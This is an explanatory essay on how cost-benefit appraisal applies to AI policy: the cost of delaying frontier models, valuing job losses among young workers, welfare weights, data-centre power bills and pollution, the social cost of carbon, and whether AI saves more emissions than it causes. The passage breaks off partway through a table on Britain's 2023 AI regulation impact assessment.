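Economists call this method real options analysis. The Green Book mentions it but warns that estimating the probabilities can create "spurious accuracy". Freeman and Groom reply that calculating ordinary present values also requires probabilities. They say that the Dutch government has used the method successfully for Rotterdam harbour and that, in one survey, well over a third of American companies reported always or almost always using it.

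### What a 90-day delay costs

Much of the current debate is about waits of weeks or months. At 3%, postponing a benefit by 90 days reduces its present value by

1 − 1.03^(−90/365) = 0.73%

For £3bn in year 30, that is £9m. If the government also postpones the £1bn of harm, the programme's net present value falls by less than £2m.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sets out principles for American AI legislation. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. The rule is meant to slow the process in which each AI system helps build a better one, so the delay it causes may differ from the wait itself.

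*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. At a 3% annual discount rate, that delay reduces a benefit's present value by 1%. With 14-day waits, the delay is 37 days and the reduction is 0.3%.

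These percentages leave out several losses. People who die during the wait get nothing from a later cure. Some benefits also end on a fixed date, so a delay shortens them. For example, a product that would be useful for ten years before something replaced it would lose about 2.5% of its useful life if it started 90 days late. A country that waits may also fall behind a rival that goes ahead.

They also leave out anything the delay achieves. If a catastrophe would wipe out the benefit, a 90-day delay makes up for the benefit it postpones if it reduces the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points, even without counting the other damage. Amodei rejects the idea that AI's dangers have fixed odds, since developers can change the odds by training and testing their systems carefully. A delay in which developers do no safety work might achieve very little.

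Amodei has argued elsewhere that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock doubt that his proposals would provide that much time. At a 3% discount rate, a two-year delay would reduce a benefit's present value by 5.7%. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. A ten-year delay would reduce the benefit's present value by about a quarter, so only a much larger reduction in risk would justify it.

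### Losses that cannot be undone

Freeman and Groom recommend real options analysis for irreversible effects, such as extinction. Its usual lesson is to delay irreversible actions, but delay can also have irreversible effects, for example if researchers move abroad and never return.

In the earlier calculation, the opportunity was certain to remain available in year 5, but it might disappear before then. If the programme has a 90% chance of success, approving it now becomes the better choice when the chance of losing the opportunity is above 39%. With a 95% chance of success, a 10% chance of losing the opportunity is enough. But if the programme has only a 50% chance of success, the government should not approve it now even if the opportunity is certain to disappear, because the programme would lose money on average.

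Permanent harm from acting has the opposite effect. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall every copy. Suppose criminals then cause £50m of damage a year forever. At a constant 3% discount rate, that damage has a present value of £1.67bn, so a 10% chance of it takes £167m off the value of approving now. That would turn the £112m gain at a 90% chance of success into a loss. A 10% chance that waiting would drive away an industry worth £50m a year forever would likewise take £167m off the value of waiting.

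People who disagree about pausing AI often fear different permanent losses. Amodei opposes a pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first, and partly because people would give up AI's benefits. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing to it. A pause on those terms leaves more options open than a permanent ban, as long as the United States could still catch up after the talks failed.

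Some AI decisions are easier to reverse than they look. If AI chips last about four years, a government that buys too many can soon decide again how many it needs. But it can't take back model weights once they are published, or give a cure to someone who died before the cure was approved.

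## How job loss is counted

The £1bn of harm in the invented programme includes lost earnings, which many official appraisals would value at close to zero. If lost earnings make up £0.4bn of that harm, an analyst who left them out would raise the programme's net gain at a 3% discount rate from £236m to £636m.

### Why appraisals often leave out lost jobs

Economists usually assume that, over a few years, total employment depends on things like central bank policy and how many people want to work. On that assumption, a project that destroys jobs in one place has no lasting effect on the national total. A translator who loses a job to AI eventually finds other work, and the country loses only what the translator would have produced while unemployed. Analysts also treat a fall in wages as a transfer, because if a firm pays its translators £5m less, its owners or customers are £5m better off.

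When AI replaces a worker, the work still gets done, unlike when a factory closes. Suppose software costing £5,000 a year replaces someone who earns £35,000. The worker loses £35,000 and the employer saves £30,000, so society is £5,000 worse off if the worker spends the year out of work. If the worker immediately finds an equally productive job at the same pay, society is £30,000 better off. Analysts who count the lost pay as a cost therefore have to count the employer's saving as a benefit. The invented programme has no early benefits, which would be true if its AI at first cost as much to run as the wages it replaced.

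In *Regulation, Unemployment, and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2012), the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner object to this neglect of job loss. They criticise American agencies for forecasting layoffs and then weakening a rule if the number seems too high, without saying what number would be too high. They want agencies to put a money value on unemployment and add it to a rule's other costs, and to count any jobs the rule creates in the same way. Their case holds even if total employment recovers, because the people who lost their jobs may earn less for decades.

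### What losing a job costs

Davis and von Wachter measured that loss in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), using American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They compared men who lost established jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who did not, and added up the difference in earnings over 20 years, discounted at 5%. The laid-off men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay if the national unemployment rate was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

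A worker earning £35,000 would lose £49,000 in a good labour market and £98,000 in a bad one. The £0.4bn of lost earnings in the invented programme is therefore what about 8,200 such workers would lose in a good market. In a bad market, the same workers would lose £0.8bn. That would raise the total harm to £1.4bn, and the programme would have a net loss of £164m at a 3% discount rate.

Much of the cost of losing a job can come after the worker has found a new one. Suppose someone on £35,000 is out of work for six months and then earns 10% less than before for 19 years. At a 3% discount rate, the six months cost £17,000 and the lower pay costs £48,700, a total of £65,700. An appraisal that counted only the time out of work would leave out about three-quarters of the loss. At a 7% discount rate, the total falls to £50,200.

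A worker's loss can be larger than society's. Some people earn more than they could elsewhere because they know a firm's machines or customers, and when they leave, that knowledge is wasted. Others earn more because of a strong union or long service, and when that premium disappears, the employer or its customers gain what the worker loses. Only the wasted knowledge reduces national output. But earnings figures leave out the effects of job loss on health and family life.

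Davis and von Wachter's estimates are for men who had been in their jobs for at least three years. A 23-year-old who has never been hired has no previous salary to lose, and so far AI seems to affect young people most.

### What the 2026 studies can attribute to AI

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. The study ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with or take over, and divides them into five groups.

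Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs rather than dismissing more.

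There are good reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. In the sample they use for this test, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18% relative to the least exposed fifth, and the adjustment halves that to 9%. Adjusting for interest rates and home working as well leaves 8%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

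The adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, since language models are good at the written knowledge that universities teach. But the divergence began partly before ChatGPT and is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warning signs and do not claim that AI caused them.

The 19% also does not measure how many people are out of work. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a nurse instead, employment falls by one in an exposed occupation and rises by one in a less exposed occupation. Both changes widen the gap, even though the graduate has a job. Overall employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, though it grew in every older age group.

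In France, too, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, according to *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the study covered over 1,500 occupations. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, and the difference was smaller for older workers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

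Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts were ending as well as starting, and that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. If a firm with 100 staff usually replaces 15 leavers a year and only ten now leave, its hiring falls by a third but it still has 100 jobs. Multiplying those 75,000 contracts by 1.4 years' pay, at €30,000 a year, would give €3.15bn of harm annually, but it would wrongly treat each contract as a lost job. The fall in hiring still harms young people, who need those vacancies most.

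Canadian evidence suggests a smaller role for AI. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports a Statistics Canada study that found little evidence that AI caused the decline. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). That points to a general slowdown, though AI could still have made it worse in some occupations. *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), also from Statistics Canada, found that employment had risen regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI, but more slowly for younger and less educated workers.

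All this research has trouble separating AI's effect on employment from other causes. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that studies of exposure show how employment trends correlate with what AI could do in an occupation. But exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways, any of which could explain part of the trend. The French finance ministry concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, partly because firms' use of it remains modest.

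Zero would still be a poor estimate of AI-caused job losses in an appraisal. If AI caused only half the job losses in the hypothetical programme, lost earnings would be £0.2bn and the net gain would be £436m. Analysts could report that figure alongside the £236m.

Estimates of job loss also need a separate cost for people whose careers start badly. Suppose a graduate expecting £28,000 earns 10% less in the first year, and the shortfall shrinks evenly until it disappears after ten years. Discounted at 3% a year, the loss is about £13,700, far below the £49,000 for an established worker. But a hiring slowdown can affect many more people than a round of layoffs.

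### When fast growth and unemployment arrive together

Job losses have been modest so far, but they could grow quickly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three paths for the American economy up to 2030. In the model, AI takes over tasks in "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. Displaced workers then look for work elsewhere, which takes time because a software engineer cannot easily become an electrician. If employers are slow to cut wages, unemployment rises more.

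| Scenario | American GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Effect on jobs by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Cognitive employment falls by about 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs is 34% higher. Labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. The economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, so that 45% share equals about 59% of what national income would have been. Workers as a group therefore earn slightly less than they would have without AI, and owners of capital receive about 80% more.

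If the £3bn in the invented programme arrived in year 4 instead of year 30, its present value would be £2.67bn at 3% and £2.29bn at 7%. The programme would pass easily at every official rate, and people would argue mainly about who received the money. Some of the harm might continue after the benefit arrived, since displaced workers can earn less for 20 years.

Korinek and colleagues leave out that long-term loss. In their model, workers who switch occupations immediately earn the full wage in the new one, with no penalty for lost skills or seniority. The model also omits the further jobs lost when unemployed people spend less. Its figures could therefore understate the harm in the extreme scenario.

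The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, so analysts cannot use it to calculate an expected number of lost jobs. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, the median answers led to something close to the substantial scenario, but public expectations are weak evidence of what will happen. Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the mild effects seen in 2026 are compatible with any of them.

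### Counting a pound by who loses it

If the gains from AI go to shareholders while the losses fall on people with less money, an ordinary total hides much of the harm. Welfare weights are meant to correct this. The weight on a pound is

(average income ÷ the person's income)^ε

where ε measures aversion to inequality. The Green Book used 1.3, and Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 in their review so that it would match μ. They want analysts to apply the weights to the costs and benefits themselves and leave the discount rate alone.

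With ε at 1.25, harm to someone on half the average income counts 2.38 times as much as harm to someone on the average income. If £0.4bn of the invented £1bn harm falls on people on half the average income and the rest on people on the average income, the weighted harm is 2.38 × £0.4bn + £0.6bn, or £1.55bn. The benefit has a present value of £1.24bn at 3%, so the weighted harm exceeds it by £315m. The programme does more weighted harm than good once people on half the average income bear more than about 17% of the harm.

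Analysts should weight the benefits too, which can change the answer completely.

| Income of everyone who benefits in year 30 | Weight | Weighted present value of £3bn | Net present value after £1.55bn of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 2.38 | £2.94bn | +£1.39bn |
| Average | 1 | £1.24bn | −£315m |
| Twice the average | 0.42 | £0.52bn | −£1.03bn |

Analysts have to compare the beneficiaries with the average in year 30, because the discount rate already allows for people being 56% richer by then. Using today's average would count the same growth twice and cut the middle figure from £1.24bn to about £0.71bn.

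Weighting gains and losses by income also changes how wage cuts are counted. Suppose workers on half the average income lose £100m in pay, and the money goes to shareholders on twice the average. Without weights, every pound counts equally, so the wage cut is a transfer with no net loss. With weights, the workers' loss counts as £238m and the shareholders' gain as £42m, leaving a net loss of £196m.

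The people who lose work to AI will not always be poor. If the £0.4bn fell on software engineers earning one and a half times the average, their weight would be 0.60 and the programme would gain £395m, more than it does without weights. Losing a job also lowers a person's income, which raises the weight. If an average earner's income halves, the weight rises from 1 on the first pound lost to 2.38 on the last, and averages 1.51 over the whole fall. For a 23-year-old on a low income who expects to be well off at 40, the weight depends on whether analysts use current or lifetime income.

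American guidance also briefly allowed weights. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 suggested an ε of 1.4, which would put the invented harm at £1.66bn. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), agencies still had to publish unweighted totals and could not use the weighted result as their main estimate if it was less informative.

### Weights or cheques

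Many economists would rather choose projects without weights and use taxes and benefits to help the poor. Suppose a project costs average taxpayers £2 for every £1 it gives to people on half the average income. With a weight of 2.38, that £1 counts as £2.38, so the project passes. But if the government could deliver the same £1 through the benefits system for £1.30, including the economic damage from higher taxes, the project would waste 70p for every £1 it delivers. A government that used weights for every decision could end up funding many inefficient ways of giving people money.

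The weights also depend on the choice of ε, which is a value judgement. Freeman and Groom consider values from 1 to 1.5 plausible. Over that range, the weight on someone with half the average income is between 2 and 2.83, and the invented programme fails throughout. For someone with a tenth of the average income, the weight is between 10 and 32, so the choice of ε could largely determine the answer. Departments also rarely know the incomes of everyone a policy will affect, especially 30 years ahead.

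These are good reasons to publish the unweighted total alongside the weighted one. The argument for relying on taxes and benefits is weaker because, as with the compensation test, the losers get nothing unless the government actually pays them.

The invented programme can pass if the government compensates the people who lost the £0.4bn, because their losses then no longer need a weight of 2.38. At £1.30 for each £1 delivered, compensation costs average taxpayers £0.52bn. Adding the other £0.6bn of harm brings the total to £1.12bn, which leaves a net gain of £116m. The programme would still pass at any delivery cost up to £1.59 for each £1 delivered. A department could reasonably use the unweighted total when the compensation has a budget and the weighted total when it does not.

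Compensation schemes have paid much less than workers lose. Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost jobs because of imports, offered retraining and income support. Workers aged 50 or over who took lower-paid jobs could receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. By Davis and von Wachter's estimate for a good labour market, someone who had earned $50,000 a year would lose $70,000. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, after Congress failed to renew it.

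AI would make such a scheme harder to run because a graduate whom no firm hired can't prove that AI was the reason, whereas a worker whose factory closes has a redundancy notice. A government could instead subsidise first jobs for all young people, but much of the money would go to people AI had not harmed. If only half reached people AI had harmed, the government would have to spend £0.8bn to get £0.4bn to them. The other half would be a transfer between people on average incomes, but the extra 30p of cost would apply to every pound. That would raise the overhead from £120m to £240m and turn the programme's £116m gain into a £4m loss.

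## How energy use and emissions are counted

The other £600m of harm in the invented programme comes from generating electricity. Suppose £300m of it is higher power bills, £100m is illness from local air pollution and £200m is climate damage. The bills and most of the illness come within a few years, but the climate damage continues for centuries.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. It expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But more people are using AI, and generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

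### How data centres raise household bills

The best-documented case is in the eastern United States, where PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 13 states and Washington DC. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners promise that their plants will be available in a future year. Electricity suppliers pay for these promises and pass the cost on to their customers. Every plant gets the same price, so a small increase in demand can be expensive for all customers.

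Suppose a small grid buys 100 megawatts (MW) at $30 per MW per day, for a daily total of $3,000. A data centre then adds 5 MW of demand, which pushes the price to $270. The total rises to $28,350, and existing customers pay $24,000 of the $25,350 increase, although they use no more power than before.

PJM's actual capacity price rose from $28.92 for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next, and has exceeded $320 in every auction since, even with a cap. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's energy regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) partly blame these auctions for the roughly 17% to 20% rise in the state's average electricity bills in 2025. They call data centres the main cause of the threatened shortage. Sherman (2026), writing about Illinois in *Data centers and your electric bills*, points out that residents can't avoid the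 cost by keeping data centres out of their own town, because the auctions cover a whole region.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), attributes $29.4bn in auction costs over four auctions to data centres (Utility Dive, 2026), out of a total of $63.6bn (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). It stresses that data centres did not cause the entire increase in auction costs. In the first seven months of 2026, the data-centre share was $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9% of the wholesale price of power.

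R Street Institute's *Anatomy of a Pennsylvania Electricity Bill* (2026) shows that one household paid $242.32 for 983 kilowatt-hours in September. Regulators set just over half of that bill, including the charge for local wires. If every customer paid the same data-centre charge per kilowatt-hour, it would account for about $10 of the bill, or 4%. This estimate excludes any effect of data centres on energy prices or the cost of new transmission lines, so the full effect could be larger.

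About $6.2bn of the $6.5bn that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for data centres that had not been built, Utility Dive reports. Some may never open, since developers can apply for a grid connection in several places for a single project. Consumer advocates and the monitor want PJM to postpone its next auction, planned for this month, until it removes data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

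New demand does not always raise prices. In the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh found that American states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally did not have larger price rises. On a grid with spare capacity, a new customer helps to pay for existing power stations and wires. PJM had little spare capacity, partly because new plants waited years to be connected. An analyst should therefore check how much spare capacity the local grid has before applying PJM's figures to a British data centre.

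Higher bills also overstate the cost to society. Some of the money pays for extra fuel or new power stations, but Lahvis and colleagues found that most of PJM's extra auction revenue went to existing plants. An ordinary appraisal treats that part as a transfer from households to the plants' owners. If £240m of the hypothetical £300m were a transfer, only £60m would remain as a cost. Applying welfare weights would add back £139m of the £240m as harm if households on average incomes paid it to shareholders on twice the average.

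PJM asked federal regulators in August to approve a different arrangement. Chilsen (2026), in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, explains that new customers needing 50 MW or more would have to secure their own supply or face power cuts when the grid is short, starting in June 2027. Those without their own supply would no longer count as demand in the auctions. AI companies would then bear more of the cost of serving them, and could pass it on to people who use AI instead of to everyone who uses electricity.

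### Air pollution near power plants

The IEA expects on-site gas generators to supply data centres with 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles. This pollution contributes to asthma and early deaths among people living downwind, who may not use AI themselves. To put a monetary value on the harm, analysts estimate how much extra pollution people breathe, how many illnesses and deaths it causes, and how much people would pay to avoid those risks.

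The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) no longer puts a money value on the health effects of these pollutants. Its new limits for gas turbines will cost industry about $22.6m a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution's health impacts dropped from EPA assessments*, but the EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) gives no dollar figure for the health benefits. The agency argues that its earlier estimates gave "a false sense of precision". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong* objects that the agency had used these peer-reviewed methods for decades. Giving a wide range of estimates would have been a better way to express doubt than giving none.

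The final rule will cut nitrogen oxides by up to 296 tons a year by 2032, compared with 2,659 tons under the version the Biden administration proposed, according to Utility Dive. In 2024 the EPA valued the health benefits of the proposed version at $27m to $92m a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*. If benefits rise in proportion to the tons avoided, the weaker rule gives up $24m to $82m of them a year. The remaining $3m to $10m is less than the rule costs industry. This is a rough calculation, since a ton does more damage near a city than in a desert, but even a rough figure in place of the blank would have helped officials choose between the two versions.

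The rule also significantly reduces permit obligations for certain "temporary" turbines at data centres, according to Clark Hill's *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026).

### The price of a tonne of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To estimate it, modellers project population, economic growth, emissions and temperature over the coming centuries. They repeat the projection with a little extra carbon dioxide in one year, and work out how much worse off people are in each later year, for example through heat deaths or lost harvests. They then discount those losses to the year of the emission and add them up.

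EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) estimated that cost at three discount rates. The table gives the estimates in 2020 dollars per tonne, as listed on the web page *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. The page describes them as conservative because they omit many kinds of damage.

| Year of emission | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $120 | $190 | $340 |
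| 2025 | $130 | $210 | $360 |
| 2030 | $140 | $230 | $380 |
| 2050 | $200 | $310 | $480 |

Lowering the discount rate from 2.5% to 1.5% nearly triples the cost of a tonne emitted in 2025, because so much of the damage is far in the future. A tonne that did $2.10 of damage in its first year, rising by 0.9% a year forever, would give similar figures of $131 at 2.5%, $191 at 2% and $350 at 1.5%. Damage more than a century away makes up about a fifth of the total at 2.5% and more than half at 1.5%.

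Later emissions cost more because they add to warming in a hotter and richer world. A tonne emitted in 2025 costs $210, and a tonne emitted in 2030 costs $230. Discounted to 2025 at 2% a year, the $230 becomes $208, so postponing emissions by five years saves only about $2 a tonne.

In *AI and climate change* (2025), the IEA put emissions from data centres' electricity use at about 180 million tonnes a year. At $210 a tonne, that causes $38bn of damage a year. Data centres used around 415 TWh in 2024, so the damage averaged about $91 per megawatt-hour, compared with PJM's wholesale price of about $117. At the other two rates, it would be $56 or $156. Unless a government taxes carbon, the data centre's owner pays for none of this damage, which falls on people around the world, many of them not yet born.

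American agencies have largely stopped using the social cost of carbon, which puts a money value on the damage from emissions. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), a memo issued in May 2025, told them to limit their analysis of greenhouse gases, citing the President's view that the social cost of carbon has "a poor basis in empirical science". *White House ends use of carbon cost* (Argus Media, 2025) quotes the memo's prediction that "few to none" of their decisions would need a money value for emissions. *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that, a month after the memo, the EPA proposed repealing carbon limits for power plants with an impact analysis that left out the climate damage.

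The administration went further in February 2026 and revoked the "endangerment finding", the EPA's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten human health. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026) explain in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* that the finding had required the government to regulate those gases and that opponents were expected to challenge the repeal in court.

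Doubts about precision are reasonable, since the choice of discount rate alone moves the figure from $130 to $360. But leaving the damage out of a net present value has the same effect as setting it at zero, and even the lowest of the EPA's three estimates is well above zero. A British assessment of AI rules, discussed in the next section, also has no carbon figure.

### One discount rate for medicines and carbon

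A low discount rate raises the value of AI's distant benefits, so people who hope for cures in the 2050s may favour one, but it also raises the cost of carbon. Suppose the invented programme's £200m of climate damage is based on the EPA's cost of carbon for 2025 at a 2% discount rate, and the other £800m of harm stays fixed. The table applies each rate to both the benefits and the climate damage.

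| Discount rate | Present value of £3bn in year 30 | Climate damage | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | £1.43bn | £124m | +£506m |
| 2% | £1.66bn | £200m | +£656m |
| 1.5% | £1.92bn | £343m | +£776m |

The lower rate still helps the programme in this example because the climate damage is small compared with the benefit. But the damage rises by 177% between the top and bottom rows, while the benefit rises by 34%. If climate damage made up more than about £450m of the £1bn at the 2% rate, moving from 2.5% to 1.5% would make the programme look worse.

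Mixing the rates can greatly change the result. Using 1.5% for the medicines and 2.5% for the carbon gives a gain of £995m, while swapping the two rates gives £287m.

The earlier figure of £236m discounts the benefit at Britain's 3% rate, so it also mixes rates if the £200m of climate damage was calculated at 2%. The difference could be legitimate, because the extra percentage point is a premium for benefits that arrive mainly in good times. But a richer world also has more property and income for the climate to damage, which would be a reason for adding a similar premium to the rate used for carbon. If warming makes people poor, that would be a reason against the premium. An official who uses two rates should have to explain which of these cases applies.

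The harms and benefits also need to cover the same people. The EPA's values include damage worldwide, whereas British appraisal counts effects on UK residents. An analyst who compares global climate damage with medical benefits to UK residents alone makes AI look worse than a consistent comparison would.

### Whether AI could save more carbon than it emits

AI can also reduce emissions, for example by finding methane leaks or controlling heating and cooling. The IEA estimated in 2025 that wide use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 Mt in 2035. That is four times the emissions from data centres in its central projection, and three times those in a projection with faster growth in AI. In the central projection of its 2026 report, data centres emit about 350 Mt in 2035, which gives the same ratio.

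To break even in 2035, AI would need to deliver a quarter of the possible savings in the central case (350 divided by 1,400), or a third in the faster one. *The Energy and AI Nexus* (2026), a presentation by Singh for the IEA, reports that data-centre emissions could reach 500 Mt, which would raise the required share to 36%.

Those shares assume that nothing offsets the savings. When AI makes driving cheaper or more pleasant, people may drive more, and the IEA warns that self-driving cars could draw passengers away from public transport. Economists call this a rebound effect. Slow uptake also matters because data centres are emitting now, while most of the savings would come later. The table assumes that rebound cancels a fifth of the savings. The last row also requires the savings to offset all data-centre emissions over the decade, assuming that savings grow evenly from zero in 2025 and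 emissions grow evenly from 180 Mt.

| What the savings must cover | Central case | Faster growth in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2035, no rebound | 25% | 33% |
| Emissions in 2035, with rebound | 31% | 42% |
| All emissions from 2025 to 2035, with rebound | 47% | 58% |

The IEA saw "no momentum that could ensure the widespread adoption" of these applications. The energy companies it surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle. Spencer and Singh add that many regulated utilities earn a return on money spent on equipment, so they have a reason to build another power line even where software would do the job more cheaply.

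AI could also cause a larger rebound if it speeds up economic growth, because people would then use more energy. The IEA estimates in its 2026 report that this could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, while widely adopted AI applications could save about 3%. Even with wide adoption, the net effect could therefore range from a 2% fall in demand to a 1% rise. An analyst who counts faster growth as a benefit of AI should also count the emissions from that growth.

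However, the comparison attributes the emissions of all data centres to AI, including those that handle e-mail and bank payments. Counting only the increase from 180 Mt to 350 Mt lowers the break-even share in 2035 to 12%, or 15% with the same rebound. This is a fairer test of new data centres, provided analysts also count only new savings.

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) make the most optimistic case of these in *Green and intelligent*. Nicholas Stern, the lead author, also reviewed climate change for the British government. The researchers estimate that AI could cut emissions from power, transport and food by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, counting other greenhouse gases as well as carbon dioxide. According to LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*, they conclude that this would outweigh the extra emissions from all data centres, including those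 not working on climate problems.

The researchers compared each sector's future with and without AI. They based the speed of adoption on three factors, which Trellis lists as cost relative to alternatives, appeal to users and ease of access. Their estimated savings are 9 to 15 times the IEA's central figure for data centres, so the conclusion would hold even if most of the savings failed to appear. But all of the savings depend on how quickly people change what they buy, eat and drive, and AI is only one influence on that.

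### Which AI produces the savings

Joshi (2026), in *The AI climate hoax*, argues that such comparisons lump together different kinds of AI, because most of the claimed benefits come from older, smaller systems, while generative AI probably causes most of the new harm. Joshi examined 154 claims that AI helps the climate. Only 26% cited published academic papers and 36% cited no evidence, according to CAAD, one of the environmental groups that commissioned the work. He found no example of a consumer system such as ChatGPT producing a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

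e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing* reports that the IEA's own claims were split about evenly between those based on academic papers, those based on company websites and those with no evidence. This is a good reason for caution about the 1,400 Mt figure. But a saving can be real even if nobody cited a paper for it, and counting claims does not show how many tonnes would be saved. AlgorithmWatch says the benefits are "dwarfed by" generative AI's growing energy use, which is plausible at today's rate of adoption but would not be true in the IEA's wide-adoption case.

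Joshi's point about attribution is harder to answer, and the IEA largely supports it. Spencer and Singh identify large general-purpose models as the main cause of growth in data-centre demand. The models used to run factories and power grids are usually much smaller, and many commercial energy tools still use older methods. A program that cuts a building's heating and cooling energy by 10% can run without a new gigawatt data centre, so its savings belong in the baseline, as do hurricane forecasts that run on a single chip.

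Some of the savings may still depend on large models. Spencer and Singh note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has improved predictions of how new materials will behave, and that engineers increasingly use language models in their work. The 1,400 Mt figure also excludes any breakthroughs AI might make, such as a much cheaper battery. Such breakthroughs are the best argument for climate benefits from large models, though nobody can yet say how many tonnes of emissions they might save.

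If half of the savings would happen without the new data centres, every adoption share in the table doubles. Offsetting all emissions over the decade would then take 95% adoption in the central case and more than 100% in the faster one. Offsetting only the increase in emissions would take 30% adoption in 2035, which is demanding but possible.

The same test applies to a single project. Suppose supporters of the invented programme claim that it will save as much carbon as it emits, and so remove the £200m of climate damage from its costs. If nine-tenths of those savings would have happened without the programme, £180m of the damage should stay in the calculation.

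## Three impact assessments that put numbers on AI rules

Governments have published calculations like these for real AI rules. The European Commission assessed the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in 2021. Britain assessed its options for regulating AI in 2023, and California assessed rules on automated decisions in 2024. All three estimated what compliance would cost companies, but their totals left out most of the harm the rules were meant to prevent.

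### Three British options that all lose money

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), which accompanied a public consultation, compared three options with doing nothing. A voluntary option would give existing regulators, such as the data protection and medicines watchdogs, a set of principles for AI. A middle option would place a legal duty on regulators to take account of the principles and set up a central team to support them. A strict option would create a new AI regulator and copy the requirements in the first draft of the EU's AI Act, including bans on some systems.

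Officials counted effects over ten years and discounted them at 3.5%, the standard British rate at the time.

| Option | Monetised costs | Monetised benefits | Net present value |
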